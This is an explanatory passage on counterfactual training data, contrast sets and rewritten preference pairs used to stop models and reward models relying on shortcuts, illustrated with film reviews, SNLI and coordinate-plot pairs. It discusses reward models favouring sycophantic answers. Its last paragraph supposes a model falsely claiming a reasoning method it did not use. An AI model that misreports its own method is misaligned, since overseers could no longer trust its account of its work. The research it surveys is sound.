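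Judging steps is therefore most likely to help when the judge can check each step against the evidence, and when the policy doesn't train for long against a fixed reward model. A proof checker meets both conditions, and so does a person with the photograph and enough time. A step reward model that has learned from text alone may meet neither. It would give a high score to "The peel in the lower left of the picture is bright yellow" by relying on what is usually true of bananas, the same shortcut that produced the answer.

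## Counterfactual data: pairs on which the shortcut fails

Developers can also keep the judging the same and change the examples. Suppose they copy every training photograph of yellow bananas and change only the bananas' colour, to green. With both versions in the training data, a model that always answers "yellow" is right only half the time, so a grader who checks only the final answer will reward a model that uses the photograph. Each original and its copy form a counterfactual pair, which is two examples that differ in one chosen respect so that an investigator can trace a change in the answer to that difference.

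Such pairs help determine how much weight the shortcut should get, which the data in the example with two features couldn't do because it had no conflicting pairs. Developers can build them by changing only the evidence, as with the bananas. They need to know what the evidence is to do this, but not which shortcut the model might take. If they know the shortcut, they can instead change a superficial feature, such as length, while keeping the quality of the answer the same.

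### Editing the evidence by hand

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to edit about 2,400 film reviews. The workers had to reverse each review's verdict, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker turned a negative review into a positive one by replacing "worst" with "wildest" and raising the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

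Suppose the word "horror" appears in 100 reviews, 80 of them negative. Workers have no reason to delete it when they reverse the verdict, so once the edited versions are added, it appears in 200 reviews, 100 negative and 100 positive. The word no longer helps to predict the verdict, and nobody had to identify it as a problem. Kaushik and colleagues found that a simple word-based classifier gave weight to "horror" and "romantic" when it trained on either the original or the edited reviews alone, but not when it trained on both.

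| Training reviews | Word-based classifier, original reviews | Word-based classifier, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Training on a mixture of original and edited film reviews, rather than the same amount of original reviews alone, lowered each model's accuracy on the original reviews by less than two points. It raised accuracy on reviews from other sources in almost every comparison. For example, BERT's accuracy on Amazon product reviews was 85.1% with the mixture and 80.0% with original film reviews alone.

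Other workers edited SNLI pairs, changing either the premise or the hypothesis so that a different label applied. Each original pair then had four edited versions, and three of the five versions shared a hypothesis but had different labels. A hypothesis-only model trained on 8,300 of these pairs scored 44.0% on ordinary SNLI, against 60.2% for one trained on the same number of unedited pairs. (The paper compares the 44% with 69%, but the model that scored 69% had about 500,000 training pairs.)

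The edits also left traces that let BERT distinguish edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This did little harm because workers edited some reviews from positive to negative and others from negative to positive, so knowing that a review was edited didn't indicate whether it was positive or negative.

### Edits that are too narrow

Weakening a shortcut doesn't necessarily make a model generalize better. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 sentence pairs and tested it on MultiNLI, which covers many more kinds of text than SNLI. It did no better than a RoBERTa model trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Both did better than a model trained on only the 1,700 original pairs, so adding the edited pairs helped, but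 no more than adding the same number of ordinary ones.

Models trained on the edited data did worse on one test, which added the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase doesn't affect the correct label, but it contains a negation, which models associate with contradiction. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edited examples strengthened this association, which may already have been present in the workers' original pairs. The edited data was also less varied, with about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary sample.

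*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Suppose the premise says that a woman's two children are eating pizza. A worker changes the hypothesis from "The two children near the lady are eating something" to "The two children near the lady are drinking something", which turns entailment into contradiction. A model can learn from this pair that the verb matters. But "two" appears once with each label, so the model also learns that the number doesn't matter. It may then fail when another hypothesis says "three children". Pairing a word with both labels, which made "horror" useless as a cue, can therefore also lead a model to ignore words it needs.

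They prove this for a linear model whose features include reliable ones the editors change, reliable ones they leave alone, and spurious ones. After editing, every feature the editors left alone is uncorrelated with the label, so the model gives it no weight. Suppose the spurious features in their setup were originally as informative as the reliable ones, and the edits cover a quarter of the reliable signal. The average squared difference between the model's output and that of an ideal model is about 0.30 when the model is trained with the edited data and 0.17 when it is trained without it. If the edits cover all the reliable features, training with the edited data reduces the difference to zero.

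Joshi and He found the same pattern in practice. They trained RoBERTa on pairs in which the worker had only inserted words, such as "tall". It scored 79.3% on new pairs of this kind but 55.0% on pairs that differed in a negation. A model trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data scored 74.9% and 69.3% on the same two sets. On a reading task, by contrast, training on pairs that differed in a single replaced word also improved accuracy on several other kinds of edit. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when they used more kinds of edits while keeping the number of examples fixed.

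Larger edits may help too. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews, keeping them similar to the originals but not limiting the rewrites to minimal changes. For judging sentiment, training on these rewrites sometimes worked better than training on human edits. But larger edits change more things at once, which makes it harder to know what the trained model learned from the difference.

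### Contrast sets

Edited examples are easier to defend as tests than as training data, because a test can reveal a failure even if it covers only a few kinds of evidence. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) propose that a dataset's creators also edit some of its test items by hand, usually so that the correct answer changes. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right.

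In one of their ten datasets, a model decides whether a sentence is true of two photographs. For a sentence about two similar dogs facing each other, the researchers changed "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three", or replaced one of the photographs. A leading model of the time scored 76.4% on the original items and 61.1% on the edited ones, and was consistent on only 30.1% of the sets. The low consistency is mostly what these accuracies would predict, because the sets had about three items each and a model that made its mistakes at random would be consistent on about 27% of them.

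The edited items weren't much harder for people. On film reviews, the researchers scored 94.3% on original items and 93.9% on edited ones, while BERT's score fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. The largest drop for people was 6.8 points, on questions about which person or thing a passage refers to.

Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a model's failures near a given example but can't confirm that the model has learned the right rule, since nobody can write every relevant edit. They also recommend keeping the edited items out of the training data because models could learn new shortcuts from them.

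### Rewriting the surface of a response

With preference data, developers can add an attractive feature to the worse response and keep the label. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried this for five features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

They first measured how much existing models overrate each feature. For 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that any general effect of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

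Four open reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. The rate was above 50%, worse than chance, for jargon and vagueness, and lowest for structure, at 12.6%. The reward models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, so a strong preference for a surface feature is not proof of an error. Commercial models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

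Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 preference pairs from the data that had trained the reward models. When only one response was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers argue that reward models amplify such imbalances. But the imbalances alone don't explain the pattern of errors, because structure had the larger imbalance, yet the models disagreed with people much less often about structure than about jargon. People may have disliked jargon more on the rewritten pairs, where nothing else distinguished the two answers.

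To correct the reward models, they took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. The chosen response stayed the same and was still labelled as better, so a reward model that favours jargon gets these new pairs wrong. They then trained the reward models further on the new pairs mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

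Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and people preferred the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefits were uneven:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

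With 100 questions per feature, the three smaller changes could be partly chance. But Bharadwaj and colleagues also give a plausible reason for the two increases. Before the extra training, the reward models' scores favoured structured answers about as much as people's judgements did, and sycophantic answers less. In the new pairs, the losing response always had the feature, so training on them moved the models further from human judgements.

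That design also creates a possible shortcut, because GPT-4o rewrites only the losing response. A reward model could learn to penalise signs of the rewriting, as the models trained on POVID learned to recognise inserted details. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, which suggests that the extra training did no broad damage, but the authors call this a coarse check. Adding pairs in which the better response has the feature would address both problems, if GPT-4o rewrote winners as often as losers.

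### Varying the prompt or the quality

*RRM* (2024) avoids having to list the superficial features by keeping the responses unchanged and pairing them with different prompts. A response written for the given prompt should beat one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts should tie. For example, if the question is about bananas, a long, well-formatted answer about tax law should tie with a short one.

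The ties discourage a reward model from scoring style. If a tie counts as half a win for each response, the model's loss on the pair is 0.69 when it scores both equally and 1.13 when it scores the longer one 2 points higher. The weakness of using responses to other prompts is that they are obviously wrong. A reward model can learn from them to check whether an answer is about the bananas without learning to check the bananas' colour.

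*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which introduces a method called Crome, also varies quality directly. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them while keeping the others as similar as it can. One answer in each of these pairs is clearly better, but Crome also adds tied pairs that differ mainly in features that shouldn't matter, such as two answers attached to a question that neither addresses. Developers don't need to know the shortcuts in advance, but they have to trust the language model's list and its rewriting. If it can't tell a sound derivation from a merely plausible one, the reward model won't learn the difference from either kind of pair.

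### What ordinary training on images teaches

*Same Reward, Different Skills*, by Ye and colleagues, tests whether better examples change what a policy learns when the reward still checks only the final answer. Their first experiments used Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which started at 17.5% accuracy. Training with the diagrams raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points. Training with a gray rectangle in place of every diagram still raised it by 12.5 points, about half as much. For the 7B model, training with gray rectangles gave 78% of the gain from training with diagrams.

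All these figures come from tests with the real diagrams. Without the diagrams, no training condition improved the 3B model's score by more than 5 points. Blind training therefore did more than teach the model to guess from the wording. It improved skills that help when a diagram is available, even though the model hadn't practised them on diagrams.

The test of which skills had improved used pairs of images that differed in one fact but came with the same question. A pair counted as solved only if the model answered correctly for both images. On plots with an arrow marking the relevant point, the share of solved pairs rose by 14.3 percentage points after normal training and 13.8 after blind training. When the question only named the point and the model had to find it, the share rose by 1.8 points after normal training and fell by 2.8 after blind training. Normal training had taught the model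 to read a value but had taught it very little about finding where the value was.

The second skill got worse with longer training. In two runs of 400 steps with real diagrams, accuracy on Geometry3K reached 43.6% and 45.3%, but the share of solved pairs with a named point fell from 45.5% before training to 40.7% and 41.3%. The benchmark score alone would not have revealed this decline. Training length may not be the only cause, because these runs also trained the image-processing part of the model and used a different reward and selection of problems.

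### The K8 example

Ye and colleagues then built training examples that require the model to find the relevant point. One plot shows eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second version, K8 is at (6, −1) and is still the lowest point, so the answer is 6.

The wording is identical in both cases, so a model that ignores the image has the same information each time. If it always gives its most probable answer, it gives the same answer twice and is right at most once, so it solves no pair of this kind, however well it has learned which answers are common. A model that answers at random could solve a pair by luck, but if it chose uniformly among the 14 possible coordinates, its chance would be 1 in 196.

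The training reward scored each answer separately, rather than requiring both answers in a pair to be correct. Each answer earned half a point for being correct and half for following the required format, so a model that always answered "−1" would still earn the half point for correctness on one of the two K8 plots. Guessing rarely earned that half point across the whole collection because no single answer was correct very often. Without the images, the untrained model was correct in 0.3% of its attempts. In the fruit bowl example, by contrast, guessing "yellow" was right 90% of the time.

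Other pairs changed which point was lowest, and some changed a detail that didn't affect the answer. Without pairs whose answer stayed the same, a model could learn that a different picture always means a different answer. The training set had 2,880 questions about plots with 8 or 12 points. Half asked for a coordinate, and the rest asked only which point fitted the description.

The main test used new plots with 20 points. The 7B model's accuracy on individual questions rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. Of the 100 pairs in which the answer changes, the number it solved rose from 27 to 79. When the researchers replaced the test images with gray rectangles, the model got every question wrong.

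They also repeated the training under two other conditions. One replaced the images with gray rectangles, and the other kept the images but added a written description of each, from which the model could often work out the answer. The table gives averages or ranges over three runs of 30 steps.

| Training input | Correct answers at the end of training | Change in accuracy on 20-point plots |
|---|---|---|
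| Image | 97% to 99% | +32 points |
| Image and written description | 97% to 99% | +12 points |
| Gray rectangle | 2% to 5% | −3 points |

The gray condition confirms that the questions can't teach the skill without the images, but it shows little else, because a model that is almost never correct gets almost no reward to learn from. The condition with descriptions is a better test of the data view. The model had the same images and reward rule and ended up earning about as much reward, but it learned much less about finding points because it could often read the answer instead. Training rewarded only the final answer in both cases, so the difference in learning came from the examples.

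The improvement carried over to some related tasks. On the test with named points, which the researchers had built before this training set, the share of solved pairs rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. On plots that marked the relevant point in a different visual style, it rose by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

Training only on these plots lowered accuracy on a broad set of ordinary questions about images from 50.9% to 41.9%, mostly because of multiple-choice questions. When one third of the training questions came from the plots and the rest were ordinary, accuracy on the broad set was 51.9%, and the model still got more than 80% of the improvement in finding points. Each mixture had only one training run, but the differences are large enough to suggest that a modest share of paired examples can be useful.

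A program can move K8 in a coordinate plot and know the new answer exactly, whereas changing one fact in a photograph of a street may also change shadows and reflections. The researchers checked whether simple classifiers could use features such as file size to distinguish the two versions of each plot. The 20-point test passed, but this rules out only the clues those classifiers could find. Xiang and colleagues, who found large gains from blind training in physics, name counterfactual pairs of images and text as a promising remedy but did not test them.

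### Who can label the pairs

Counterfactual data can sometimes avoid the problem of unreliable raters. Someone who inserts an error into a correct proof knows which version is worse, even if most raters would miss the error. The person making the edit supplies the label, as the program does in the K8 example. But they need a correct proof to start from, and they must be sure the edit broke it.

Counterfactual pairs don't help when nobody can establish which answer is right. If two doctors disagree about a diagnosis, a developer can't create a reliable pair by deciding that one of them is wrong. Asking raters to settle such cases brings back the problem of raters who follow the shortcut themselves. The method in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* has this weakness to a lesser degree, because it assumes that the original raters chose the better response.

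Some tasks also require more knowledge than others. Most people can identify the words in a film review that express an opinion, but deciding which facts could change the answer to a long legal question may take as much expertise as answering it. An incomplete list of those facts is risky because, as Joshi and He's results show, the model may learn to disregard the ones that nobody thought to change.

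### Cost and reach compared with judging steps

Editing by hand is slow. In pilot studies by Kaushik and colleagues, workers took about five minutes to edit a review and four to edit a sentence pair. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each edit and $0.15 for each check, and spent $10,778 in total. Gardner and colleagues relied on researchers, who needed 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits in most datasets, or one to three minutes each, but about 15 minutes per edit in a grammar task.

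The 800,000 step labels in PRM800K would take over 2,200 hours at ten seconds each, while the edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected would take roughly 1,000 hours at the pilot rates. The datasets serve different purposes, so these figures don't show which method gives more improvement for the money. When a program can generate the pairs, as with the coordinate plots, each example costs close to nothing and the labels are exact. A program can often do this for mathematics problems too, by changing the numbers and recalculating the answer so that a remembered result is no longer correct.

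The difference is larger during training, when judging steps usually requires a step reward model, with the weaknesses described above, whereas counterfactual questions with known answers need only an answer checker. Such questions can also test reasoning that a model doesn't write down. If a model answers both K8 questions correctly and reliably does the same on new pairs, its answers must depend on the plots, whether or not it shows any working.

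Judging steps works better when a task offers few useful edits but someone can check an argument line by line. It can also penalise false statements in an explanation. A model that finds K8 correctly in both plots could still misstate another point's position, or claim to have compared the points from left to right when it hadn't. A step judge with access to the plot could catch the misstated position, but not the false claim about the model's method. A checker that compares only the two final coordinates would catch neither.
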